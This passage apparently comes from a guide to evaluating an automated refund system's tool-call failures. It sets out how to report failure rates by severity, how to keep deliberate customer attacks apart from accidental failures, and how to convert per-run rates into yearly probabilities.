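| A timeout on call 4 always lasts through call 5 | 4.0% | $6.49 |
| One cache makes calls 2, 3 and 5 stale together in 1% of runs | 1.1% | $50 |

The last row has the same failure rate as the first, but its average loss is over 70 times as high. A report should therefore separate failures by severity.

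It should also keep hostile causes separate from chance. If some customers cause C deliberately, adding their share to the accidental rate would mix an assumption about customers into a figure that otherwise comes from tool logs. It is clearer to report the attack success rate with the number of attempts, then show the result for several values of the hostile share $\eta$. The earlier average loss of \$5 per run is based on an assumed $\eta$ of one in 1,000, and it falls to 5 cents if $\eta$ is one in 100,000. The share can also rise after the test, since a customer who gets \$5,000 this way has a reason to try again and to tell others.

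A rate per run is easier to judge when the report converts it to a probability over a period of use. At 10,000 refunds a day, for example, the chance of at least one accidental C in a year is about 97%.
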